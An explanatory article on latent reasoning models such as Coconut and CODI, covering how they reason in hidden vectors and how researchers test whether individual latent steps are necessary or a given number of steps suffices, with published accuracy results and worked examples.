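# Testing which latent reasoning steps a model needs, and how many it takes before its answer can be read out

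## Latent reasoning models and the two questions asked of their steps

A latent reasoning model is a language model that does its intermediate computation in hidden vectors before it answers. It leaves only a short list of these vectors, whereas more familiar reasoning models write their steps in words that a person can read, a practice called chain-of-thought. Research on these vectors has concentrated on two questions: whether the answer depends on one particular vector, and how many vectors the model has to produce before the correct answer can be read out.

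Most of the evidence comes from two training methods, Coconut and CODI, and from small models. The models are GPT-2 and versions of Llama and Qwen with roughly one to four billion parameters.

### One question, in words and in vectors

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as many on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total from Monday through Wednesday. How far does he walk on Wednesday?

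A model with written reasoning writes 4 × 6 = 24, then 4 + 24 = 28, then 41 − 28 = 13, and answers 13. Each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes takes one pass through the network. A pass ends in a last-layer hidden state, a vector with 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2. The model multiplies this vector by its output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and uses that token's embedding, the vector that represents it, as the next input. The chosen token is the only information from the last-layer hidden state that the next pass receives.

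Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cut out the token. Their method, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), runs like this:

1. A special begin marker follows the question and switches the model into latent mode.
2. The pass over this marker yields a last-layer hidden state, h_1. The model picks no token and takes h_1 itself as its next input.
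3. The next pass yields h_2, which becomes the input after that, and so on until the model has used up its latent budget T, the number of latent steps it may take.
4. An end marker switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

The number of latent steps is fixed in advance, usually at six. Hao and colleagues tried a classifier that would end the latent phase automatically, but it worked about as well as a constant length, so they kept the constant length because it was simpler. CODI runs the same loop but passes each state through a small two-layer network and then a normalisation layer before it re-enters the model. In both designs, later positions can attend to all earlier ones, so the answer can draw directly on states such as h_1 or h_3 without going through the last state.

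Shen and colleagues also looked at what CODI's states contain on Walt's question. They multiplied each state by the model's vocabulary matrix to see which tokens scored highest, a method called vocabulary projection or the logit lens.

| Position | Token the state favours most | Matching written step |
|---|---|---|
| Begin marker | 24 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Latent position 1 | ! | |
| Latent position 2 | 28 | 4 + 24 = 28 |
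| Latent position 3 | !" | |
| Latent position 4 | 28 | |
| Latent position 5 | >> | |
| Latent position 6 | 28 | |
| Answer | 13 | 41 − 28 = 13 |

Three of the states favour punctuation. Shen and colleagues guess that these are placeholders or transitional states in a multi-pass calculation, but the example does not test this. The number 13 is not among the top five tokens at any latent position, so the model presumably does the last subtraction after the end marker.

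The table lists seven states for a budget of six because the state at latent position 6 never becomes an input; the end marker is the input instead. Some papers number the states from 0 and others from 1, so it helps to check the numbering before comparing their step-by-step results.

### How the two methods train the hidden steps

Nobody can specify the correct hidden vector for a step such as "4 × 6 = 24", so both methods use written steps to train the latent ones indirectly.

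Coconut starts with ordinary training on full written reasoning. At stage k, k × c latent steps replace the first k written steps in the training examples, where c is the number of latent steps per written step. For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues set c = 2 and used three stages, which gives the six latent steps. A further stage removed any remaining written reasoning from longer problems. On Walt's question, stage 1 would leave two latent steps followed by "4 + 24 = 28" and "41 − 28 = 13"; stage 2 would leave four latent steps and the last equation; stage 3 would leave six latent steps and the answer. The loss, the error that training reduces, counts only the text after the latent steps, so h_1 is trained only to help predict that text and need not resemble "4 × 6 = 24".

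Accuracy depends heavily on the staging. GPT-2 trained in stages correctly answered 34.1% of GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic. The same base model reached 16.5% when trained to answer at once and 42.9% when trained with written reasoning. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained with all six latent steps from the start, accuracy fell to 14.4%, slightly below the model with no reasoning. Larger models gained less from Coconut, which raised Llama 3-8B from 42.2% to 43.6% with one latent step per written step.

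CODI drops the stages and has one model do two jobs at once. As the teacher, it learns to write the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it gets only the question, produces six latent steps and learns to give the answer. A third term in the loss pulls the two together at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer begins:

L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_KD

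L_KD = (1/M) Σ_l | h_l(teacher) − h_l(student) |

Here M is the number of layers, h_l is the hidden activation at layer l on the colon token, and α, β and γ are weights. Training on L_KD adjusts only the student's activations, so they move towards the teacher's.

Shen and colleagues delete the last written step from the teacher's text. Otherwise the teacher could copy 13 from "41 − 28 = 13" to the colon, and the student would learn to imitate an activation that reflects copying. Leaving the last step in lowers GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%. Removing L_KD instead lowers it to 24.5%, and removing the small network between steps lowers it only to 42.5%. The full method nearly matches written reasoning on GPT-2 (44.1%), but on Llama 3.2-1B it reaches 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning.

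CODI's training directly constrains the state at the colon, and Coconut's directly constrains the text that follows the latent steps. Neither guarantees that a given latent step performs the function of a given written step, or any function at all. High accuracy does not show that the latent steps are needed, because training may have taught the model to solve the question without them.

### The two questions

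Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, put both questions to Coconut and CODI models.

A step necessity test checks whether the final answer depends on h_t, the latent state at step t. The evaluator replaces h_t with another vector, keeping the question, the weights and the earlier states the same. The model then recomputes everything after step t, and the evaluator checks whether its answer differs from that of the undisturbed run.

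*Budget sufficiency* concerns how many latent steps are enough for the correct answer to be readable. The evaluator ends the latent phase after k steps, makes the model answer at once, and looks for the smallest k that gives the correct answer.

Necessity compares the model with itself, so a step can be necessary for a wrong answer. Sufficiency compares the model with the answer key.

A result on one question does not fix the result on the other. Suppose an invented model with a budget of six behaves as follows on Walt's question:

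| Run | Answer |
|---|---|
| Stop after step 1 | 24 |
| Stop after step 2 | 13 |
| All six steps, undisturbed | 13 |
| All six steps, h_5 overwritten | 28 |

The model needs only two steps to reach the correct answer, but overwriting the fifth state in the full run changes that answer. When the model stops after step 2, only h_1 and h_2 exist, so it answers from those. In the full run it can use all six states, and it may rely on h_5. Li and colleagues describe this as a difference between availability and stability: the answer may be available at an intermediate step while later steps still consolidate it. The same four runs also fit another explanation, in which step 5 might contribute nothing when intact and the answer might change only because the foreign vector put in its place disrupts the model.

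The reverse can also happen. In CODI's run on Walt's question, the subtotal 28 appears at three positions. A model that stores its subtotal three times could still give the same answer if an evaluator overwrote any one copy. No single step would then test as necessary, even though stopping before the first copy would give a wrong answer.

### Pearl's probabilities, and what "decodable" adds

In the study of causation, "necessary" and "sufficient" also have a stricter meaning that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a cause X and an effect Y, each either present or absent, the probability of necessity is the chance that Y would have been absent without X, given that both were in fact present. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives the example of a patient who was exposed and fell ill, where the probability of necessity is the chance that the patient would have stayed well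 without the exposure. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance that Y would appear if someone brought X about, given that both were in fact absent.

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to add missing steps to written reasoning and remove redundant ones. They define sufficiency for the whole chain, and necessity for a single step within a chain that produced the correct answer.

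The same words refer to different quantities in measures of latent steps. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and overwriting h_5 changes 12 answers, 9 of which were originally correct. Li and colleagues count every change, including a wrong answer that becomes right, so the flip rate is 12/100 = 0.12. A necessity measure in Pearl's sense would include only the 60 originally correct answers, so it would be 9/60 = 0.15.

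The gap is wider for sufficiency. If the model gets 30 of the 100 questions right with no latent steps and 60 right after two, early stopping counts two steps as sufficient for all 60. Pearl's version would instead measure the fraction of the 70 initial failures that the two steps correct, which is 30/70, or about 0.43, if the 30 initial successes all stay correct. Reporting that two steps suffice for 60% of questions therefore does not show that the steps produced those answers.

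Latent models have an advantage for causal study because an evaluator can see the same case both with and without the cause. If the model decodes without randomness, the evaluator can run the same question twice, once with the original state and once with a replacement, and compare the outcomes. Nobody can do this outside a computer, and *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* cites Pearl's examples in which a causal network determines only a range for each probability. It is still unclear which replacement to use, since no vector simply means "step absent".

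"Decodable" is a weaker claim than either word. Information is decodable from a state if some procedure can extract it, even if the model never runs that procedure. A linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on frozen hidden states, might recover 24 from h_1 even if the rest of the model doesn't use it.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, show a Coconut run on a question about Carmen, who solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Successive states project to 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the total, in order. Such matches are common. Among the questions that CODI answered correctly, Shen and colleagues found the reference intermediate results in the top five tokens 97.1% of the time for one-step problems and 75.0% for three-step problems. These figures show that the intermediate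 results are present in the states. Testing whether the answer depends on them requires changing a state and checking whether the answer changes.

Li and colleagues use "decodable" more narrowly, for an answer that the model itself gives after early stopping.

### The test sets

Six data sets recur in this work, and they differ in how much step-by-step calculation a question seems to demand.

| Data set | What it contains | Size |
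|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems like Walt's | 1,319 test questions |
| GSM8K-Aug | A GPT-4 expansion of the GSM8K training set, with the reasoning as bare equations | 385,620 training questions |
| CommonsenseQA | Five-way multiple choice on everyday knowledge, such as what GPS services have replaced (an atlas) | 1,221 test questions |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps, such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal | 229 test questions |
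| PrOntoQA | True-or-false questions about made-up categories ("each yumpus is a lorpus"), six steps each | 800 test questions |
| ProsQA | A choice between two made-up categories, three to six steps, with more false trails than PrOntoQA | 500 test questions |

Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA questions to require search. Each question describes a network with an average of 23 entities and categories and 36 links, and the model has to find which of two categories a given entity can reach by following the links.

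### Why researchers measure this

Latent steps take little time to run, which is much of their appeal. On an Nvidia A100 processor, Shen and colleagues timed Llama 3.2-1B at 0.73 seconds per GSM8K problem with written reasoning, 0.27 with CODI and 0.16 with no reasoning. CODI takes 0.11 seconds longer than no reasoning because it runs six latent steps and two markers, at about 0.014 seconds each. If two steps were enough, stopping there would save around 0.055 seconds, a fifth of CODI's total. This saving is modest with six steps, but it would grow if the model were set to run more.

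Oversight is the more important reason. Written reasoning does not always faithfully show how a model reached its answer, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that people use it to judge how far to trust the output, and that safety researchers have called for developers to preserve it. A monitor of a latent reasoning model has only vectors to read, and translating a vector into fluent text would mislead more than inform if the answer does not depend on that vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found this problem on PrOntoQA and ProsQA, where their models almost always gave the same answers without any latent steps. They recommend that researchers establish that a model needs its latent steps on a given data set before trying to interpret them.

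## First test: does the model need any latent steps at all?

The simplest test removes every latent step at once. If a model answers just as well with a latent budget of zero, its accuracy is no evidence that any particular step does useful work. The test needs two runs per question and no access to hidden states:

1. Run the model with its full budget and no randomness in decoding, and record which questions it gets right.
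2. Run the same weights on the same questions with T = 0, by placing the end marker directly after the begin marker.
3. Read a sample of the outputs from the second run. The model should go straight to its answer. If it writes out equations first, the run has measured written reasoning instead.
4. Count b, the questions it gets right only with latent steps, and c, the questions it gets right only without them.

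Let b be the number of questions the model answers correctly only with the latent steps, and c the number it answers correctly only without them. Removing the steps changes accuracy on n questions by (c − b)/n. If the steps made no difference, each of the b + c questions would be equally likely to fall in either group, and McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption. Reporting both counts is useful because accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. If b = c = 100, accuracy stays the same even though 200 questions switched between correct and incorrect.

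### Results on GPT-2, with two control models

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Coconut and CODI models with six latent steps. They trained separate models for ProsQA, the search problem with made-up categories, and for GSM8K arithmetic. They also trained two controls, each changing one part of Coconut's recipe.

The *pause-token control* keeps Coconut's staged training and its thought positions, but fills those positions with learned vectors that are the same for every question, instead of feeding each hidden state back as the next input. Each position still attends to the question and passes through every layer, so the control removes only the feedback between steps and keeps the extra computation. Aswal and colleagues use it mainly to check whether readable patterns in latent states depend on that feedback.

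The *perturbed-curriculum control* keeps the feedback and the number of latent steps but mixes up the order of the training stages. Each update uses the scheduled stage with probability 0.7 and a different stage with probability 0.3. Comparing this control with Coconut isolates the effect of the training order.

| GPT-2 model | ProsQA, full budget | ProsQA, no steps | GSM8K, full budget | GSM8K, no steps |
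|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 ± 1.3 | 97.8 ± 1.3 | 35.7 ± 2.5 | 7.7 ± 1.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 ± 3.5 | 80.0 ± 3.5 | 41.8 ± 2.7 | 25.6 ± 2.4 |
| Pause-token control | 95.4 ± 1.8 | 95.6 ± 1.7 | 26.4 ± 2.4 | 21.4 ± 2.2 |
| Perturbed-curriculum control | 96.0 ± 1.7 | 91.8 ± 2.4 | 30.8 ± 2.5 | 39.1 ± 2.6 |

Each figure is the percentage of test questions answered correctly, with a 95% interval. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they do not account for differences between training runs.

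On ProsQA, removing Coconut's latent steps changed the outcome of one question in 500. The pause-token control also scored above 95%, so a model can do well on this data set without feeding any state back. Only the perturbed-curriculum control became less accurate, losing 32 correct answers and gaining 11.

Arithmetic is different. Without its steps, Coconut lost 391 questions and gained 21, a net fall of 370/1,319, or 28 points. CODI lost 297 and gained 72. (These paired counts put CODI at 24.8% without latent steps, slightly below the figure in the table.)

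These falls do not measure how much the latent steps add to what GPT-2 could learn to do without them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 to answer GSM8K questions directly and it reached 16.8%, about twice Coconut's accuracy with its latent steps removed. Part of Coconut's fall therefore probably comes from the unfamiliar format. By the end of its training, latent steps always came before the answer, so it never had to learn to answer without them.

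The Llama-3.2-1B results reinforce this caution. On ProsQA, removal did not change the outcome of any question for any of the four models. On GSM8K, Coconut fell from 33.2% to 12.1% and CODI from 44.6% to 23.5%, but the pause-token control also fell, from 26.8% to 3.9%, even though it has no fed-back states. The control may need the computation at the pause positions, or it may just fail when the format changes. A large fall after removal therefore shows that the model relies on having the block of positions there, but does not show that it relies on what the latent states contain.

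### When removing the steps raises accuracy

The GPT-2 model trained with the perturbed curriculum scored 8.3 points higher on arithmetic without its latent steps. Test-set noise is an unlikely cause, since the model correctly answered 184 questions it had missed with the steps and missed only 74 it had answered correctly.

The latent steps had a large effect on the answers, and on balance it was harmful. The answers to 258 questions, about a fifth of the test set, changed between right and wrong. The fact that accuracy did not fall therefore doesn't show that the steps have no effect.

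Coconut's training may explain this. Earlier stages of its curriculum contain written reasoning, and the perturbed version keeps returning to other stages throughout training. With no latent steps available, the model may write out its equations instead. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues measured for GPT-2 trained on written reasoning. If the model did this, the test compared latent reasoning with written reasoning, and we learn little from it about whether the model can answer with no reasoning at all. Reading the outputs would show whether it did, and an evaluator could prevent the problem by supplying the opening words of the answer straight after the end marker. CODI needs the same check because it also learns to write out its reasoning when it acts as its own teacher.

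The rise did not recur on Llama-3.2-1B, where the perturbed-curriculum model's accuracy fell from 51.7% to 49.4%. It missed 95 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 64 it had previously missed. Both accuracies are again near that of written reasoning (53.3%) and far above ordinary Coconut's 33.2%. The rise on GPT-2 appeared in only one trained model, so it does not show that mixed stages generally make latent steps harmful.

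### How training can produce the gain

Papers that introduce latent reasoning methods usually compare a latent model with a separately trained model that answers immediately, but the two also differ in their training. Coconut and CODI are trained on written solutions, which the direct-answer model's training data lacks, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that some of the GPT-2 latent models were also trained for more passes over the data. Either difference could explain the latent model's gain.

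A *multi-mode model* removes this confound. It is a single model trained to answer directly, with written reasoning, or with latent reasoning. The evaluator compares the three modes on the same questions. Because the modes share weights and training data, any difference between them must come from what the model does at test time.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe took this design from a 2025 post by Cywiński and colleagues on interpreting latent reasoning. They trained 12 multi-mode models, one for each combination of two methods, two base models and three data sets. The table gives the latent mode's accuracy minus another mode's, in percentage points, so a negative number means latent reasoning did worse.

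| Model | GSM8K, latent minus direct | PrOntoQA, latent minus direct | ProsQA, latent minus direct | GSM8K, latent minus written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −19.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −29.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +5.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −3.5 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | −2.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −19.9 |

CODI's measured gain from latent steps on Llama-3.2-1B depends on whether the direct answers come from a separately trained model or the same one. Shen and colleagues reported 55.6% on GSM8K for CODI and 30.9% for a separate direct-answer model, a gain of 24.7 points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a similar gain, 25.9 points, when they trained the two models separately. In their multi-mode model, which can answer with or without latent steps, the latent mode scored 2.4 points below the direct mode. The important result is that the gain of about 25 points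 disappeared. The 2.4-point deficit is about 32 of 1,319 questions, which is weak evidence that latent steps do harm.

On the two logic data sets, the direct and latent modes perform almost identically. This weakens the case that latent search explains Coconut's best-known result, in which separately trained GPT-2 models score 98.0% on ProsQA with Coconut, 76.0% with direct answers and 74.2% with written reasoning. In the multi-mode model, Coconut's latent mode still beats written reasoning by 6.0 points, but so does the direct mode. CODI shows the same pattern on GPT-2, where its latent mode beats written reasoning by 7.4 points but the direct mode by only 0.2. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI leads written reasoning by 1.6 points on ProsQA and trails it by 6.2 on PrOntoQA.

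The only sizeable gain that remains is CODI's 5.9 points on arithmetic with GPT-2, less than a quarter of the apparent gain of 25.4 points under separate training.

Learning three modes at once may weaken one of them. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained their Llama models separately, CODI scored only 3.4 points below written reasoning on GSM8K. In the multi-mode model, the gap was 19.9 points. If the written mode kept its separate score of 59.4%, the latent mode would be at 39.5%, well below the 56.0% of a dedicated CODI model, and the direct mode would be at 41.9%, well above the 30.1% of a dedicated direct-answer model. On that assumption, the gain from latent reasoning over direct answering disappeared partly because direct answering improved and partly because latent reasoning got worse. The multi-mode result shows that this network, after this training, gets nothing from its latent steps,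 but a network trained only on latent reasoning might get more.

This also helps explain why Aswal and colleagues found a 21-point fall for the same method, base model and data set. Their CODI model had not been trained to answer with an empty latent block, whereas the multi-mode model had been trained to answer directly. A model can depend on its latent steps even when a differently trained model would do just as well without them.

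### Removing the steps and retraining without them

Three accuracies are needed to keep these effects apart: A_on, for the latent model with its steps; A_off, for the same weights with the steps removed; and A_sep, for a model trained separately without latent steps. The published gain then splits into two parts:

A_on − A_sep = (A_on − A_off) + (A_off − A_sep)

The first bracket is the drop from removing the latent steps. The second is the difference that training makes when neither model uses latent steps, and it can be negative if the latent model performs badly without them.

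Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, report enough results to fill in all three. Their model writes its reasoning in words and inserts latent steps along the way. In the training data they place these steps wherever the model gave the next written token a low probability. The input at a latent step is a blend,

e = α · h + (1 − α) · e_pred,

where h is the hidden state from the previous position, e_pred is the average of the likely next tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, and α sets the balance. Liu and colleagues trained Llama models on GSM8K and averaged accuracy over four sets of arithmetic word problems.

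| Version | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.4 | 68.8 |
| Same weights, latent steps ignored at test time | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Retrained with pause tokens at the latent positions | 41.1 | 61.6 |
| Separate model with written reasoning only | 50.5 | 61.7 |

The second and third rows are two of the paper's four ablations; the other two change how the model places and builds its latent steps. Liu and colleagues take the falls of 9.1 and 6.5 points in the second row as confirmation that latent reasoning at test time is necessary and beneficial. The last row, from their main comparison, makes this less clear for the smaller model. A 3B model that never learned latent steps scores 50.5%, only 1.9 points below the full method. In the equation, 1.9 = 9.1 − 7.2, so the trained 3B model depends heavily on its latent steps, but training created most of that dependence. For the 8B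 model, 7.1 = 6.5 + 0.6, so the fall after removing the latent steps is a fair estimate of what the method adds.

The pause-token row shows a model that keeps the latent positions but loses the information fed into them, so it does not show the effect of training without latent reasoning. In the 3B model, these empty positions seem to lower the score, because the pause-token version scores 9.4 points below the model with written reasoning alone. Its 11.3-point deficit against the full method therefore overstates the value of the latent states. At 8B, the pause-token and written-only versions score almost the same, so this overstatement does not occur.

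The effect also varied between test sets, which the averages don't show. Ignoring latent steps lowered the 3B model's score by 21.6 points on MultiArith but only 2.4 on SVAMP. The 8B model scored 1.7 points higher on SVAMP without them, though that is only about five questions out of 300.

### Does the benefit sit in the weights?

If latent steps can improve a model during training and then become unnecessary, their benefit might lie entirely in the weights. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) argues for this based on a chess model.

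The model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, reads a chess position, writes a five-part analysis and names a move. Kshirsagar replaced the written parts one at a time, each with two latent steps, as in Coconut. The share of legal moves reached 48% with two parts replaced but fell to 19% with three, so he continued from the version with four latent steps and three written parts. He then applied reinforcement learning, which samples answers from the model and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Illegal moves got the lowest score. The share of legal moves rose to 61%, while agreement with the chess engine Stockfish's preferred move stayed at 9 to 10%.

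Kshirsagar intervened on the four latent steps before and after reinforcement learning, and repeated the later test on 1,000 positions. The table gives the percentage of legal moves.

| What happens to the four latent steps | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One fixed average vector replaces each state | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
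| Random vectors of matched length replace them | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Positions removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens fill the positions | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| All-zero vectors fill the positions | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

(The undisturbed model scores 58% here and 61% in the main evaluation. Kshirsagar attributes the gap to small numerical differences between runs of the same weights.)

Removing the latent states has little effect. Across 1,000 positions, the model lost 44 legal moves and gained 24, a 2-point fall that is statistically detectable. Replacing the states with a fixed vector has even less effect. This fits another of his measurements, which found that the states for different boards were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992 (1 means the same direction), so they had little board-specific content to lose. The last two rows mostly reflect inputs that the model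 cannot handle. In the larger test, it produced a properly formatted answer only 83.3% of the time with padding tokens and 19.0% of the time with zeros.

The results support a narrow version of the claim, that the improvement from reinforcement learning does not depend on latent computation at test time. With the latent positions removed, reinforcement learning still raises the share of legal moves from 44% to 57%, about as much as with them in place.

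It is much less clear that the improvement came from *latent* training. Any training stores its effects in the weights, so the question is whether the same reinforcement learning would have worked as well on a model without latent steps. Kshirsagar's comparison model, which reasons entirely in words, reaches 52%, but it is not a matched control because it started from a different checkpoint and trained for 500 steps at a higher learning rate, compared with 150 for the latent model. Each version also comes from a single training run. The three written parts of the analysis remain available in every condition, and the model may do most of its useful reasoning in them.

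### Why dispensable steps may still be active

Unchanged accuracy after removal shows that the model can do without its latent steps, but not that the steps were unused when they were present. A model might work through its latent states when it has them and get the same answer straight from the question when they are removed. Aswal and colleagues point out that such backup computation is common in language models.

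They tested whether latent steps still have any influence in the ProsQA models, whose accuracy hardly depends on them. For each step, they found the directions in the latent state along which small changes most affect the model's error. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, there were about 12 such directions out of 768. They then multiplied the part of the state along those directions by a factor between 0 and 100. Removing that part with a factor of 0 left accuracy intact. Large factors changed more answers than equally strong changes along random directions did, in both Coconut and the pause-token control.

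The latent states can therefore still influence the answer. But a state amplified 50 or 100 times is far from anything the model normally produces, so this experiment doesn't show that the states usually influence the answer.

In a second experiment, which used ordinary latent states, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one ProsQA question, copied its latent states into a run on another question with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards the first question's answer. Copying the full states had practically no effect, and copying only the contribution of the attention layers had a small effect. There is strong evidence that Coconut doesn't need its latent steps on ProsQA, and only weak evidence that they contribute much to its answers when present.

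## Testing a single step by overwriting its state

Li and colleagues use the step necessity test to find which latent steps a model relies on, which removing the whole latent block cannot show. The test overwrites one latent state at a time.

They describe the model as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from earlier ones. An experimenter can replace one equation and leave the others alone. For a latent reasoning model with budget T, the equations are

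h_t = f_t(x, h_1, …, h_{t−1}; θ), for t = 1, …, T

y = g(x, h_1, …, h_T; θ)

Here x is the question, θ stands for the model's weights, f_t is the computation that produces the state at step t, and g is the computation that turns the question and the states into an answer y. The test runs like this:

1. Run the question with the full budget and save the answer.
2. Run it again up to step t and replace h_t with another vector, h̃. Li and colleagues use all zeros by default, though averages and noisy copies are also possible.
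3. Let the model recompute h_{t+1} to h_T, starting from the overwritten state.
4. Decode the answer with the same settings, reduce it to a number or an option letter, and compare it with the saved one.
5. Repeat for every question and every step.

The flip rate of step t is the share of questions whose answer changes:

Flip(t) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i(t) ≠ ŷ_i]

N is the number of questions, ŷ_i is the answer to question i without the overwrite, and ŷ_i(t) is the answer after the overwrite. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

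In CODI's run on Walt's question, h_1 is the state that favours 24, Tuesday's distance. Replacing h_1 with zeros removes that copy of 24, but the model still has the question and could multiply 4 by 6 again in its next pass. If it still answers 13, the question adds nothing to Flip(1). The flip rate therefore counts a question only when the rest of the run fails to make up for the overwritten state.

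### Choices to settle before the first run

Overwriting the state h_t removes only part of a step. The state is the last-layer output of one pass through the network, but that pass also stores keys and values at every layer, vectors that later positions attend to. If the evaluator replaces h_t just before it becomes the next input, these keys and values stay in memory, and the model can still use them when producing its answer. Replacing them as well is a stronger intervention and may give a higher flip rate on the same model.

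CODI has a small network and a normalisation layer between steps, so the effect of overwriting a state with zeros depends on where the evaluator writes them. Zeros written after these layers reach the model unchanged, but the layers turn zeros written before them into a fixed vector that may look much more like an ordinary input. Li and colleagues define h_t as the last-layer hidden state, which suggests that they overwrite it before these layers. In Coconut, the same overwrite feeds the model plain zeros.

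Numbering the states by latent position can produce a false zero. With a budget of six, the model never feeds back the state at the sixth position, so overwriting it will produce no flips in any model.

Random variation, by contrast, can make a step seem to matter when it doesn't. If the model samples its answers and two undisturbed runs disagree on 5% of questions, a flip rate of 0.05 is no evidence that the step matters. Greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, removes most of this variation, but small numerical differences can remain, as they did in Kshirsagar's chess experiments. The evaluator can detect them with a dummy overwrite, which replaces h_t with an identical copy and should produce no flips.

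The evaluator should also count garbled outputs separately from other flips. An output with no readable answer differs from the saved answer, so it would count as a flip, but it may show only that the model cannot process the replacement vector.

### Recomputing or freezing the later steps

Because Li and colleagues recompute every state after h_t, their flip rate includes what the answer reads directly from h_t and what reaches it through later states. This is the *total effect*. To measure the *direct effect* alone, the evaluator would keep the later states from the undisturbed run:

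ŷ_direct = g(x, h_1, …, h_{t−1}, h̃, h_{t+1}, …, h_T; θ)

An experiment on a very small model shows how much the two can differ. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model with six latent steps on chains of arithmetic with known intermediate results. In the two-step version, the model gets three numbers and has to multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1, taking the remainder after division by 50 each time. Given 6, 9 and 4, it should get 5 (the remainder of 55) and then 21.

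Liang and Pan used activation patching, which reverses the overwrite test. They doubled the second number, which in this example changes the intermediate result from 5 to 9 and the answer from 21 to 37. They then copied one state from the original run into the run with the doubled number and checked whether this restored the original answer.

In a separate experiment, they stopped the answer position from attending to the two markers and all six latent positions. Accuracy on questions the model normally got right fell from 100% to 3.8%. They then reopened one position at a time to see how much information the answer position could get directly from each.

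| Position | Accuracy recovered by copying in the original state | Accuracy when only this position is open |
|---|---|---|
| Begin marker | up to 100% | 4.9% |
| Latent position 1 | about 80% | 87% |
| Latent position 2 | about 70% | 97% |
| Latent position 3 | 0% | 94% |
| Latent position 4 | 0% | 80% |
| Latent position 5 | 0% | 47% |
| Latent position 6 | 0% | 28% |

Copying the original state at the begin marker can restore every answer, although the answer position can read almost nothing from that marker directly. The effect must travel through later states, so a test that held those states fixed would miss it. The answer position can read the intermediate result from latent position 3 in 94% of cases, but copying the original state at that position restores no answers, probably because positions 1 and 2 still hold the corrupted result. A small total effect therefore doesn't show that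 a state holds no information.

A model can also derive the answer from the question itself. One control in the intervention tests in *CALR* (2026) prevents this by giving the part of the model that writes the answer the latent states but not the question that produced them. Li and colleagues leave the question available, so their flip rates measure how much a model relies on a state when it can also use the question.

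### From changed answers to accuracy

On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a flip rate of 0.15 means about 198 answers changed. The 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,319), or about 1.9 percentage points, either way. At the same flip rate on StrategyQA's 229 questions, it would extend 4.6 points either way.

Suppose the 198 changes divide as follows:

| Change after the overwrite | Questions |
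|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 90 |
| Wrong to right | 40 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 68 |

Accuracy falls by (90 − 40)/1,319, or only 3.8 points. The flip rate better measures whether the answer depends on the state, while the accuracy loss better measures whether the state helps. *CALR* reports intervention effects in points of accuracy. When it swaps in the latent states of another problem, it also reports an unchanged-answer rate, which is the share of answers that stay the same, correct or not, and equals 1 minus the flip rate.

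Changes from one wrong answer to another make flip rates hard to compare between data sets. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so these changes cannot occur on StrategyQA unless the output is garbled. If the 68 changes of this kind in this example were excluded, the flip rate would be 130/1,319, or about 0.10.

Flips and accuracy both ignore how strongly the model favours its answer. To capture this, researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns before and after the overwrite, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

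D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) is the original probability of token v and q(v) is its probability after the overwrite. Suppose the model gives 13 a probability of 0.80 and 28 a probability of 0.20, and an overwrite shifts them to 0.60 and 0.40. The answer is still 13, but the divergence is 0.092. If the probabilities instead shift from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.0008. A high flip rate can therefore come from many questions on which the model was nearly undecided, and overwriting a state can change the model's confidence considerably while flipping few answers.

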